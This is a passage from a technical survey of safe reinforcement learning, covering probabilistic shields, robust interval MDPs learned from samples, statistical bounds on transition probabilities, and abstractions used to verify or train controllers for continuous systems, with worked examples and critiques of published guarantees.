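In the streaming task, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty but may use its fast setting in at most 20 of 40 steps. The colour-bomb and bridge tasks are grid worlds where the agent must avoid bombs or lava, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction. The Pac-Man agent collects coins while avoiding one ghost, and the safety model leaves out the coins.

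The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1 in the colour-bomb and bridge tasks. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in the bridge tasks. The quickest route to the reward in those tasks is straight across the lava. Unshielded PPO found this route immediately, while the shielded agent had to discover the bridge or a way round. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraints, but neither optimised the reward in every task.

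Very low thresholds may put CPO and PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the comparison with λ = 0.5, averaging over three runs instead of ten. CPO then found the best policy in media streaming and the first colour-bomb task, though more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both. In the second colour-bomb task and the bridge tasks, neither algorithm converged within a million steps.

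An agent can stay within the threshold and still fail during training. The limit applies to each episode separately, so the expected number of failures can grow with every episode. Pac-Man episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so 500,000 training steps contain at least 500 episodes. With λ = 0.01, the guarantee allows an average of five captures in 500 episodes. If a single failure would destroy the robot, the designer has to choose λ based on the risk over the whole of training.

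The guarantee also relies on exact transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a risk budget but replaces the computed β with a learned estimate, called a backup critic, so the agent needs no model. The guarantee then depends on the critic's accuracy, which may be poor early in training. The theoretical results are mainly for deterministic environments.

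## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics must be learned from data?

A shield with a violation budget keeps the risk of a violation during a run below λ, but only if the transition probabilities in its model are correct. Engineers rarely know these probabilities for a real machine and have to estimate them from recorded steps. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency of each transition.

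A shield that treats such point estimates as exact loses its guarantee. In the earlier example of the robot and the hole, crossing the ledge had a true risk of 0.15. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the engineer simulates 20 crossings. The robot falls at most twice with probability 40%, in which case the observed frequency is at most 0.1 and the shield allows the crossing. This error becomes more likely when there are more actions. With ten ledges of the same true risk, each simulated 20 times, the probability that at least one has an estimate of at most 0.1 is 99%. The calculation of the least achievable risk then selects such a ledge, because it takes the minimum over all actions. A point estimate also does not show how much evidence supports it, since 2 falls in 20 crossings and 200 falls in 2,000 both give 0.1.

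### An adversary that chooses the probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. For each state and action, the lower bounds must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1 (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*). Otherwise no probability distribution would fit between them. Interval MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs, in which each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state.

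The agent now plays against an adversary. The agent chooses the action, the adversary chooses a distribution μ from P(s, a), and chance then picks the next state according to μ. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee is 1 in unsafe states. Elsewhere it satisfies the robust Bellman equation

β(s) = min over a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

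As in an ordinary MDP, the smallest solution is the right one.

With intervals, the adversary's best choice is easy to compute. The adversary gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. Suppose every estimate in the robot example has a margin of 0.05. Creeping across the ice leads to the hole with probability 0.05 to 0.15, to the ice with 0.45 to 0.55, and to the goal with 0.35 to 0.45. The lower bounds add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to assign. The hole gets 0.1 of this, which brings it to its upper bound, and the ice gets the other 0.05. The worst distribution is 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, and the risk β on the ice satisfies β = 0.15 + 0.5β, so β = 0.3.

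| Choice | True risk | Worst case within the margins |
|---|---|---|
| Creep on the ice | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Run on the ice | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Path from the start | 0.1 | 0.165 |
| Ledge from the start | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The engineer can build a robust shield for a threshold of 0.165. The true system allows 0.12, but the engineer cannot build a robust shield for that threshold because they do not know the probabilities exactly.

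*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) traces efficient methods for the robust Bellman equation to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both assume that the adversary chooses probabilities separately for each state and action, which can make the result more pessimistic. For example, even if the same unknown wind blows over the whole floor, the adversary can choose a gale in one cell and calm in the next. But *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that without any such assumption, the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets of probabilities.

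### How wide the intervals have to be

The Clopper–Pearson method, described earlier for test runs, also gives bounds on transition probabilities. Suppose N samples of an action include k that led to s′, and the interval may be wrong with probability τ. The upper bound is the probability at which k or fewer such samples would occur with probability τ/2. For k = 0 this is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

If none of 1,000 samples led to an unsafe state, the upper bound on the probability of reaching one is 0.53% at 99% confidence. But a model has many transitions, and a single wrong interval can make the shield unsafe. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. If a total error probability of 5% is divided equally among 10,000 transitions, each interval can have at most a 0.0005% chance of being wrong.

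| Error allowed per interval | Upper bound after 1,000 samples | Possible risk if repeated for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a single transition) | 0.53% | 41% |
| 0.0005% (5% shared over 10,000) | 1.28% | 72% |

The true risk may well be zero, but the engineer cannot prove from the samples that it is below 72%. To lower the bound for 100 steps to 1%, the engineer would need about 128,000 samples of each such action, all without an unsafe outcome.

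The stricter confidence contributes far less to this problem than repetition does. Making the error 2,000 times smaller raised the bound by a factor of only 2.4, because the bound depends on the logarithm of τ.

The bound also depends on the statistical method. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of √(ln(2/τ) / 2N) on either side of the estimate. For the second row of the table, this margin is 8%, about six times the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1.28%, and matching that bound would take about 39,000 samples. Hoeffding's margin is no narrower for rare events than for common ones, although a shield depends mostly on rare events. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter methods exist.

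### Transitions that never appear in the data

Even if a billion samples contained no unsafe outcome, the upper bound on its probability would still be above zero. If the engineer has no other information, the model has to allow a step to the hole from every state, including the goal. The adversary then gives each of these steps some small probability, and in a run without a time limit the robot eventually falls. The worst-case risk is therefore 1 from every state, so no shield exists for any threshold below 1.

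The engineer therefore has to add an assumption. One option is to assume that the graph of the MDP is known and only the transition probabilities are uncertain. Galesloot and colleagues do this, as does *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that can only move to a neighbouring square, but less so for a machine that may have unknown faults.

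The other option is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability p_min. If p_min is 2%, a transition with an upper bound of 1.28% cannot exist, provided that the interval contains the true probability. In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a related test, which adds up the lower bounds of all the successors observed so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so there can be no other successor. A leak that occurs once in 1,000 steps would violate the 2% assumption, and the shield would not account for it.

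If the graph is unknown, the error budget must also be divided among all conceivable transitions, which leaves less for each. One of the test models used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has 1,040 states and two actions, and therefore about 2.2 million conceivable transitions. If a 5% budget is divided equally among them, the upper bound on the probability of a transition that has not occurred in 1,000 samples is 1.8%.

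An interval that starts at zero also lets the adversary remove a transition by setting its probability to 0. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either is impossible or has a lower bound above zero. Suppose a robot's wheel is stuck, and each attempt to free it succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 0.2. A robot that keeps trying will get free with probability 1, whatever the adversary does. If the interval is 0 to 0.2, the adversary can choose 0 every time, and the robot may stay stuck forever. In a stable model, the adversary cannot remove a transition, so the methods for ordinary MDPs still find the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1.

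### Confidence in the model and safety of the behaviour

A guarantee learned from data contains two probabilities. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, state their goal with one nested inside the other. In the notation used here, it is

Pr over datasets [ Pr(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − λ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over runs of the system, and the outer one is over the datasets that the engineer might have collected. With λ = 1% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of those datasets lead to a policy that is safe in at least 99% of runs. The guarantee does not cover policies learned from the other datasets.

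If the model is right, failures are scattered over the runs, but if the dataset was unrepresentative by chance, the same error affects every run on every robot that shares the model. More driving with the same model does not average that error out.

For a single run with a freshly learned model, the total chance of failure is at most δ + (1 − δ) · λ, or 5.95% in this example. Lowering λ to 0.1% reduces this only to about 5.1%, because most of the total comes from δ. For the model with 10,000 transitions, reducing δ from 5% to one in a million while keeping the same zero-count bound takes only 1.8 times as many samples.

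### A shield for a robust MDP

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published their robust shield in June 2026. It keeps the violation budget of their earlier method, but the average of the next budgets must now stay within the current budget even when the adversary chooses the worst possible probabilities.

The shield runs on a finite abstraction, although the real system may have infinitely many states. At each step, it uses only the abstract state and its own memory (the remaining budget and the progress of the safety requirement) to return the set of allowed choices. The agent still observes the full state and picks from that set. In the Pac-Man test, the shield uses the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, which give 4,624 abstract states. The agent also observes the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible arrangements for each abstract state.

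By the soundness theorem, every policy that follows the shield violates the requirement with probability at most λ, whatever distributions the adversary picks, and the agent always has an allowed choice. If the learned intervals contain the true probabilities, the real system is one of the cases the adversary could have chosen, so the same limit holds for it. The shield's guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the intervals.

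As before, an upper bound on β is enough. A function is a valid upper bound if it equals 1 on unsafe states and applying the robust Bellman equation to it once does not increase its value at any state.

#### What optimality needs

A second theorem shows that an agent using the shield loses little or no reward compared with the best safe policy. This theorem requires an extra condition, conditional determinism, which means that the sequence of abstract states and actions so far determines the sequence of concrete states.

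To see why, suppose that a fair coin toss affects only the reward, so the abstraction leaves it out. After the toss, the agent can either stop, which is safe, or go, which always leads to the unsafe state. Going earns a reward of 1 after heads and nothing after tails. With λ = 0.5, the policy "go after heads, stop after tails" is safe and earns 0.5 on average. But the shield receives the same abstract state after heads as after tails and has no data showing that the coin is fair. It therefore has to limit the probability of going to 0.5 in both cases, so the agent earns only 0.25 on average.

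Pac-Man meets the condition if the coins always start in the same places, because Pac-Man's route then determines which coins are left. One of the media-streaming tasks in the experiments does not meet it, because its abstraction keeps a danger level and the time but drops the data buffer, which fills and empties at random. The shield is still sound for that task, but the optimality theorem does not apply.

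Where the condition holds, the loss depends on how accurately the program has computed β. If the largest error is e, the slack at the start is d = λ − β(start), and total returns lie between −B and B, the loss is at most 2B · e/(e + d). With e = 0.001, d = 0.05 and B = 1, that is about 0.04. A learned model adds a further loss that shrinks as the intervals do. The bound on this further loss includes the expected time until a run is decided, and the general estimate of that time grows exponentially with the number of states. The bound is therefore mainly informative about the limit of unlimited data.

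#### Tests against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with two versions of each. The first shield used the true probabilities and the second used point estimates. The other two were robust shields with an overall confidence of 95%, one with a known graph and one with only a known p_min. Sample sizes went up to 20,000 for each state and action.

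The shield built from point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, even though its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level whenever they existed, but with too few samples they did not always exist. In the version of Pac-Man with unreliable controls, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy could be proved safe enough. With more samples, agents under the robust shields earned more, and their results approached those of agents under the shield built from the true probabilities.

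These tests are weaker evidence than the theorem for the strictest requirement, a safety probability of 99% in one of the grid worlds. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and an agent that is safe in only 95% of episodes would complete all 15 without a failure 46% of the time.

The program also simplified budget allocation by adding the same margin to the minimum budget of every next state, instead of letting the agent decide how to divide the budget. This is sound, but it rules out policies that save their whole allowance for one situation, so the optimality theorem does not fully apply to the agents in the experiments.

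### Collecting the data safely

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action, including dangerous ones, in every abstract state before building the shield. This is safe in a simulator, but on a real machine the dangerous actions could cause harm, so the engineer needs another source of data.

Galesloot and colleagues build an interval MDP from a fixed dataset recorded by an existing policy. They compute a shield for the worst case, then improve the policy using only actions the shield allows. On four benchmarks, shielding in most cases prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case performance, especially when data was scarce. Their shield does not account for the risk already taken, so, like the δ-shield, it does not keep the risk of a whole run within the threshold.

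*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead recomputes the shield while the agent learns, which forces a tradeoff between safety and exploration. Suppose the risk threshold is 20%, and the data so far puts the risk of an action between 10% and 30%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the samples that might show the risk to be 12%. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows the action, which produces the data but gives up the guarantee in the meantime. Repeated recomputation also weakens the overall guarantee. If each of 20 successive models may be wrong with probability 5%, the union bound on the probability that at least one is wrong reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing about all 20 together. The allowed error probability therefore has to be divided among the updates as well.

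### From samples to an abstraction of a continuous system

In a continuous system, the samples cover only some of the states in a cell, and the others may have different transition probabilities. Samari and colleagues sort the known ways of accounting for the unsampled states into statistical arguments, bounds on how fast the dynamics vary, and structural knowledge such as monotonicity. For example, if the fuller of two tanks always stays fuller under the same inflow and outflow, the next levels reached from the two ends of a cell bound those reached from every level in between.

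Nazeri and colleagues combine statistics with a bound on how fast the dynamics vary, called a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is L, two states at distance D that receive the same action and the same random disturbance lead to next states at most L · D apart. The engineer needs to know L, or an upper bound on it, but doesn't need to know the dynamics or observe the disturbances.

In the tank example L is 1, because the same drop moves two levels by the same amount. Suppose one sample under "off" starts at level 2.6, in the cell [2, 3), and ends at 1.5. The point of the cell farthest from 2.6 is 2.0, which is 0.6 away. With the same disturbance, every level in the cell would therefore have ended between 0.9 and 2.1. This range overlaps the cells [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3), so the sample counts towards the upper bounds of all three transitions. No single cell contains the whole range, so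 the sample counts towards no lower bound. The program does this for every sample and applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the two counts.

The range correctly includes levels below 1, which the sampled run never reached. But it also includes levels above 2, which the tank cannot reach from this cell with that drop. To reduce such errors, Nazeri and colleagues divide each cell into smaller pieces called voxels. With four voxels, the sample at 2.6 only has to represent levels between 2.5 and 2.75. The range shrinks to 1.35–1.65, which lies inside [1, 2), so the sample now counts towards the lower bound as well. The cell takes the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound of its voxels. The voxels are not abstract states, so the final model stays small.

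#### Parking a car with 200 million samples

In the experiment, a car with noisy speed and steering had to reach a parking area in a maze without touching the walls. The car's state had only two dimensions. Nazeri and colleagues used 200 million samples, 121 possible inputs and a 12 × 12 grid. The resulting interval MDP had 144 states, 827 actions and 8,199 transitions. Building it took 72 minutes, and computing the best policy took less than a second.

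Without voxels, the proved probability of success was too low to be useful. Four voxels per cell gave useful bounds and nine gave better ones, but using more voxels left fewer samples for each. With nine per cell, each pair of voxel and input had only about 1,275 samples.

Nazeri and colleagues allowed each interval an error probability of 5% divided by 10,000 and concluded that the whole abstraction is correct with probability at least 95%, because it has fewer than 10,000 transitions. This count looks too low, because each transition combines the intervals of nine voxels and the program picked the inputs after seeing the data. A strict union bound would cover every interval that the program might have used, up to about 23 million. This would raise the upper bound for an unseen transition only from about 1.0% to 1.6%.

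The Lipschitz assumption is harder to repair, and the bouncing ball does not satisfy it. If two balls start at almost the same height, one may hit the ground just before the end of the period and the other just after. When the period ends, the first is moving up and the second down, however close together they started.

Other methods make different assumptions about smoothness. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, learn the transition probabilities for all states as a single function, so samples from one cell also inform the estimates for others. They then build a finite abstraction from this function and its error bound. The guarantee assumes that the true function belongs to the class the method can represent.

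### Abstractions tighter than intervals

Even perfect intervals lose information, because they bound the probability of each destination separately. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, illustrate this with a system whose noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges. The next state lies in cell 1 or 2 for the first range, in cell 2 or 3 for the second, and so on up to cell 5 or 6 for the fifth.

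No range leads to one cell for certain, so all the lower bounds are zero. The upper bounds are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others. If cells 1, 2 and 3 are unsafe, the adversary can give them probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, for a total risk of 1. The true risk is at most 3/5, because the fourth and fifth ranges always lead to cells 4, 5 or 6.

A set-valued MDP keeps the missing information. It gives each noise range c its fixed probability P(c) and lets the adversary choose only among the cells that this range can reach. The worst-case risk of an action is then

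Σ P(c) · max β(s′), with the sum over all ranges c and the maximum over the cells s′ that c can reach.

In the example, this gives 3/5. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise ranges, the result is never looser than an interval MDP's. They also tried adding bounds on groups of cells to an interval MDP. This helped, but it requires solving a linear program for every state and action in each round, and two of the three runs on a three-dimensional unicycle exceeded the six-hour limit.

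The table shows the proved probability of success, averaged over 100 starting cells, and the time to compute it once the abstraction was ready.

| System | Abstract states | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP | Success in simulation (set-valued) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 95.7% in 17 min | 98.4% in 4 min | 99.9% |
| Unicycle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 47.9% in 7 min | 70.7% in 24 min | 90.9% |
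| Heating of four rooms | 20,737 | 85.7% in 1 min | 97.5% in 7 min | 100% |

The improvement was largest where the interval MDP had done worst. The method took more computing time in three and four dimensions, because each noise range can reach many cells and these sets of cells overlap. It also assumes that the dynamics and the noise distribution are known. If P(c) must be estimated from data, these probabilities need intervals too, which take up another share of the error budget.

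## Can the agent learn on the abstract states themselves?

With the shields described so far, the agent observes the exact state, and only the shield uses cells. An agent can also learn on the cells, and its policy then receives the cell (12, 3) instead of a position of 12.7 m and a speed of 3.2 m/s. A table with one value for each cell and action is finite, so the agent can try every entry many times. The trained policy also takes the same action everywhere in a cell, so a program with the dynamics can draw the arrows for that action and check the policy on the resulting graph. However, the cell alone may not determine what happens next.

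### What the agent loses with the exact state

Suppose a pump raises the level in a tank by exactly 0.5 per step, and the cells have width 1. A level that has just entered the cell [2, 3) is in its lower half, so it will still be in the cell after the next step. A level that was already in the cell one step ago is now in the upper half and will leave on the next step. The next cell therefore depends on the previous cell as well as the present one, so the sequence of cells isn't Markov even though the level is. The standard proof that Q-learning converges therefore doesn't apply.

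Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, prove that Q-learning on cells converges anyway. The agent must explore with a fixed policy under which the system settles into a single long-run distribution of states, and must try every action in every cell infinitely often. The table then converges to the optimal values of a finite MDP. The transition probabilities of this MDP are weighted averages over the states in each cell, like those in reward-preserving aggregation, and each state's weight is the share of time the system spends there during exploration.

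The result therefore depends on how the agent explored. For example, if the robot on the table restarts after each fall, the risk it learns for *work* is the fraction of its visits to the table cell in which it is at the rim. The agent also has to keep trying dangerous actions in every cell, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator.

Kara and colleagues also bound the loss from using cells. If D is the largest distance between two states in the same cell, the learned policy's total discounted cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most

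2αD / ((1 − γ)² · (1 − γK)).

Here α limits how fast the cost of a step changes with the state, K limits how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the state, and γK must be below 1. With α = K = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2,000 · D. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost is at most 10. Bringing the bound on the loss down to 1 on a state space of length 1 takes 2,000 cells. In k dimensions, halving the bound takes about 2ᵏ times as many cells.

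### Learning a policy for an unknown continuous system

A bound on average cost doesn't directly limit the probability of failure. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) bounds the probability of meeting a requirement within T steps, such as reaching an exit without touching a wall. The engineer doesn't need to know the dynamics. An automaton tracks progress towards the requirement, and the agent learns on pairs of a cell and an automaton state. It receives a reward of 1 when the automaton first accepts and 0 otherwise, so its expected total reward is the probability of meeting the requirement.

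The finite abstraction appears only in the proof, and nobody has to compute it. It has one representative state per cell, whose transition probabilities stand for those of the whole cell. For any policy on the cells, the probabilities of meeting the requirement in the real system and in the abstraction differ by at most

ε = T · d · H · L.

The cell size d is the largest distance between two states in the same cell. The regularity constant H limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. L is the size, such as the length or area, of the set of states that the requirement concerns. Replacing a state with its representative moves it by at most d, which changes the density at any point by at most d · H. Adding up this change over the set gives the factor L, and the errors of the T steps also add up. Lavaei and colleagues conclude that a learning algorithm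 that converges on the abstraction finds a policy within 2ε of the best possible one.

The engineer has to know H or an upper bound on it. If the next state is a times the present one, plus the effect of the control and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then

H = 2|a| / (σ√(2π)).

An upper bound on |a| and a lower bound on σ are therefore enough. Lavaei and colleagues also suggest estimating H from recorded runs, but the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

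#### How fine the grid has to be

In one case study, a heater has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps. Here a is about 0.978 and σ about 0.316, so H is about 2.47. This version of H already covers all possible next states together, so the factor L is unnecessary. The published bounds equal T · d · H, or 24.7 · d. An error of 0.05 requires a d of about 0.002, or about 1,000 cells. With ten heater settings and ten time steps, the agent learns 100,000 values. A full transition table for the same cells and settings would have 10 million entries.

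The number of cells rises quickly as the requirements get harder. Keeping the room in range for 1,000 steps with the same error would take 100,000 cells. Two such rooms with independent noise would take about 7.8 million cells even for ten steps, because H doubles and the grid gains a dimension. Less noise also makes the bound worse. Halving σ doubles H, and without any noise H is infinite, because two slightly different temperatures then lead to distributions that don't overlap.

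In the second case study, a traffic light has to keep the number of vehicles on a stretch of road below 20 for ten steps. The table compares the success probability learned in a million episodes with the best probability on the same grid, which Lavaei and colleagues computed from the known dynamics.

| Cell size d | Room: learned | Room: best on grid | Room: ε | Traffic: learned | Traffic: best on grid | Traffic: ε |
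|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.247 | 0.986 | 0.9995 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.494 | 0.998 | 0.9995 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.975 | 1.234 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 2.468 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 4.936 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.319 |

On the finest grid, the best policy for the room succeeds with probability 0.975 in the abstraction, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.728 in the real room. When d is 0.05 or more, ε exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. The traffic bounds are 15 times smaller because the noise is about six times as large and the next state depends less on the current one.

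The learned figures are the agent's own value estimates, so some exceed the best achievable probability. The guarantee applies only to the policy that learning converges to. A finer grid tightens the guarantee but takes more episodes to learn, so the finest grid did not give the best learned figures.

The argument also relies on convergence theorems for finite MDPs, which don't cover this case. The real system does not jump to the representative state after each step, so the cells the agent observes are not Markov. The result of Kara and colleagues suggests that learning would still converge, but to an abstraction with averaged probabilities. Since all states in a cell are within d of each other, the same error per step should apply to the average. However, their theorem is for discounted costs over unlimited time, so it doesn't directly cover a deadline of T steps. In a simulator, the engineer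 can keep the cells Markov by moving the system to the representative state after every step.

In Lavaei and colleagues' third case study, a model of a BMW with seven state variables has to steer around an accident on a highway. Even ten divisions per variable would make 10 million cells, so they trained a neural network instead of using a grid. They used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that has no convergence guarantee. With a reward only for success, the agent did not learn the task in 10,000 episodes. After they added small rewards for progress through the automaton, it learned the task in under 5,000. They prove that sufficiently small progress rewards leave the set of best policies unchanged.

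### Training a neural network on intervals

A neural network can also take the cell itself as its input, which avoids a table with an entry for every cell. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each cell by its lower and upper bounds in each dimension. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 might lie in the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02]. The network then receives the numbers 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. It needs twice as many inputs as usual, but the learning algorithm stays the same. Jin and colleagues added this step to deep Q-learning, DDPG and PPO.

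After training, a program builds the graph of the controlled system, beginning with the starting cell:

1. It runs the network once on the cell to get the action.
2. It computes a box that contains every state to which this action can lead from the cell, and widens the box if the system is subject to disturbances.
3. It draws an arrow to every cell that the box touches, and repeats the procedure for each new cell.

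If the network accelerates to the right in the example, the box might be [0.11, 0.39] × [0.015, 0.025], which touches four cells. The abstraction is sound because every real successor lies in the box. The model checker Spot then determines whether every run in the graph meets the requirement. The dynamics must be known, and deterministic apart from bounded disturbances. The program never analyses the inside of the network, so a larger network makes the check hardly any harder. Methods for policies trained on concrete states usually do need that analysis.

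| Task | Requirement | Cells explored | Time | Result without disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle stays within 90° of upright | 1,100 | 2 s | Proved |
| Pendulum | Whenever the angle is at most 0, the angular velocity is later at least 0 | 1,100 | 2 s | Not proved |
| Mountain Car | Car reaches the goal | 1.3 million | 19 min | Proved |
| Cart-pole | Pole and cart stay within their limits | 10 million | 4.1 h | Stopped at the limit |
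| Four cars in a row | No collision | 10 million | 6 h | Stopped at the limit |

Jin and colleagues attribute the failed proof to a spurious path. They report that the last two requirements were verified on part of the state space, which is much weaker than a proof. The program explores the graph one step at a time, so it can rule out violations only for the steps it completed before stopping.

The successful proofs cover very few starting states. In the standard version of Mountain Car, the car starts anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4, but the proof covers only starts between −0.5001 and −0.5, which is 1/2,000 of that range. The cells were so small that the whole grid would have about 25 billion, and the check was feasible only because the car could reach so few of them from this narrow range of starts.

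In all four tasks, networks trained on intervals eventually earned about as much reward as networks trained on exact states, though they lagged behind for part of the training in Mountain Car and the four-car task. Jin and colleagues recommend starting with large cells and shrinking them by hand until the reward matches that of ordinary training. For the cart-pole, cells of size 0.01 in every dimension led to much lower reward than ordinary training, but reducing the size to 0.001 for the pole's angle alone nearly eliminated the difference.

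They left it to future work to guide training with counterexamples from the model checker. A later framework, Trainify, does this by splitting cells when a check fails. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) compares Trainify with a method that analyses the network itself during training. That method needed fewer training steps in most tasks, but Trainify's checks should be faster because it treats the network as a black box.

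### Letting a neural network choose the abstract states

A grid divides the whole state space, including regions the agent never visits. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) instead learn the abstract states from the runs of a trained policy. They train a variational autoencoder, whose encoder network compresses each state into a short code and whose decoder network reconstructs the state from that code. The codes are 9 to 16 bits long, giving 512 to 65,536 abstract states. The same training produces a "distilled" policy, which imitates the original but receives only the code, and the transition probabilities between codes. A model checker can then analyse the distilled policy on the finite model.

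Some bits in each code store labels such as "unsafe", so no code includes both safe and unsafe states. The encoder can still fail by mapping nearly all states to the same few codes. In the cart-pole task, only two codes remained in use when the training data was sampled uniformly. Sampling more often from rarely used codes helped prevent this.

The learned model may lack real transitions, so it isn't sound in the sense used so far. Delgrange and colleagues measure its error instead. For each state and action, they compare the true distribution of the next code with the model's distribution, and take the largest difference in the probability of any set of codes. The average of these differences is the transition loss. It is hard to compute directly, but the average of

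1 − P(next code | present code, action)

over recorded steps estimates an upper bound on it, where P is the model's probability. By their formula, about 33,400 steps suffice to estimate this upper bound to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence.

If the transition loss is ℓ, the discounted probabilities of reaching an unsafe state in the real system and in the model differ on average by at most

γℓ / (1 − γ).

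As with rewards, a failure after k steps is weighted by γᵏ. In tests on five standard control tasks, the measured bound on ℓ was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. With ℓ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 19.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.05, ℓ would have to be at most about 0.0005.

The true loss may be much lower than the measured one. If a perfect model gives two next codes a probability of 0.5 each, the sampled loss is 0.5 although the true loss is 0. Even a deterministic system looks random after encoding, because the code omits the exact state. The distilled policies eventually obtained about as much reward as the originals, which suggests that the codes keep the information that matters for reward, but this result is not evidence about rare failures.

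#### Which states the bound covers

This bound uses an average over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment over the long run, weighted by how often it visits them. It doesn't cover the original policy, whose behaviour may differ. If a robot spends one step in a thousand beside a hole, the model can be completely wrong there and still have an average loss of only 0.001. For two particular states with the same code, Delgrange and colleagues multiply the bound by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of visiting them. In a continuous space, the probability of visiting any exact state is usually zero, so this version gives no bound.

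This is a serious limitation for a safety guarantee, because a good policy rarely comes near danger and the data therefore contains little about the states where an error would matter most. The some-state rule applies equally to every state in a cell, however rarely the agent visits it.

### When the policy moves away from its data

The problem gets worse if the agent uses the learned model to improve its policy, because the new policy may visit different states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the agent almost never takes a certain action, so the states it leads to hardly affect the loss. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, though the true rewards are negative. The best policy in the model then always takes this action.

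Grouping states can cause a similar error. Suppose the agent reaches one state with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, and its current policy earns the same from both, so the encoder gives them the same code. A second action earns 2 in the first state but −200 in the second. After a few lucky trials, the agent may switch to this action in both states. Its average reward is then 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02, which is worse than before, even though the action is best in the first state.

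*Deep SPI* extends the error bound to new policies that stay close to the one that collected the data. If the new probability divided by the old one stays below 1/γ for every state and action, and the model is smooth enough, the losses measured under the old policy bound the difference in return between the model and the real environment under the new policy. For γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1.01, so one update can raise an action's probability from 0.5 to at most about 0.505. The practical algorithm builds on PPO, which commonly allows changes of 10 to 20%, and the theorem doesn't cover changes that large at this value of γ. The bound concerns reward, so it covers safety only as far as the reward reflects it.

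The experiments nevertheless suggest that controlling the losses helps. In a small maze built like the example with the shared code, ordinary PPO gave the two critical squares almost the same code and scored about 4.8. The new algorithm kept their codes distinct and scored about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it performed better overall than PPO and an earlier method that uses the same losses, and its transition losses were lower.

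Other work aims for abstract states that contain everything relevant about the past. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* proves that a certain training objective achieves this at its global optimum, if the model can represent the true distribution. The reward and the next abstract state over a stretch of several steps then depend only on the present abstract state and one other learned variable. The theorem doesn't bound the error of a model that hasn't reached the optimum.

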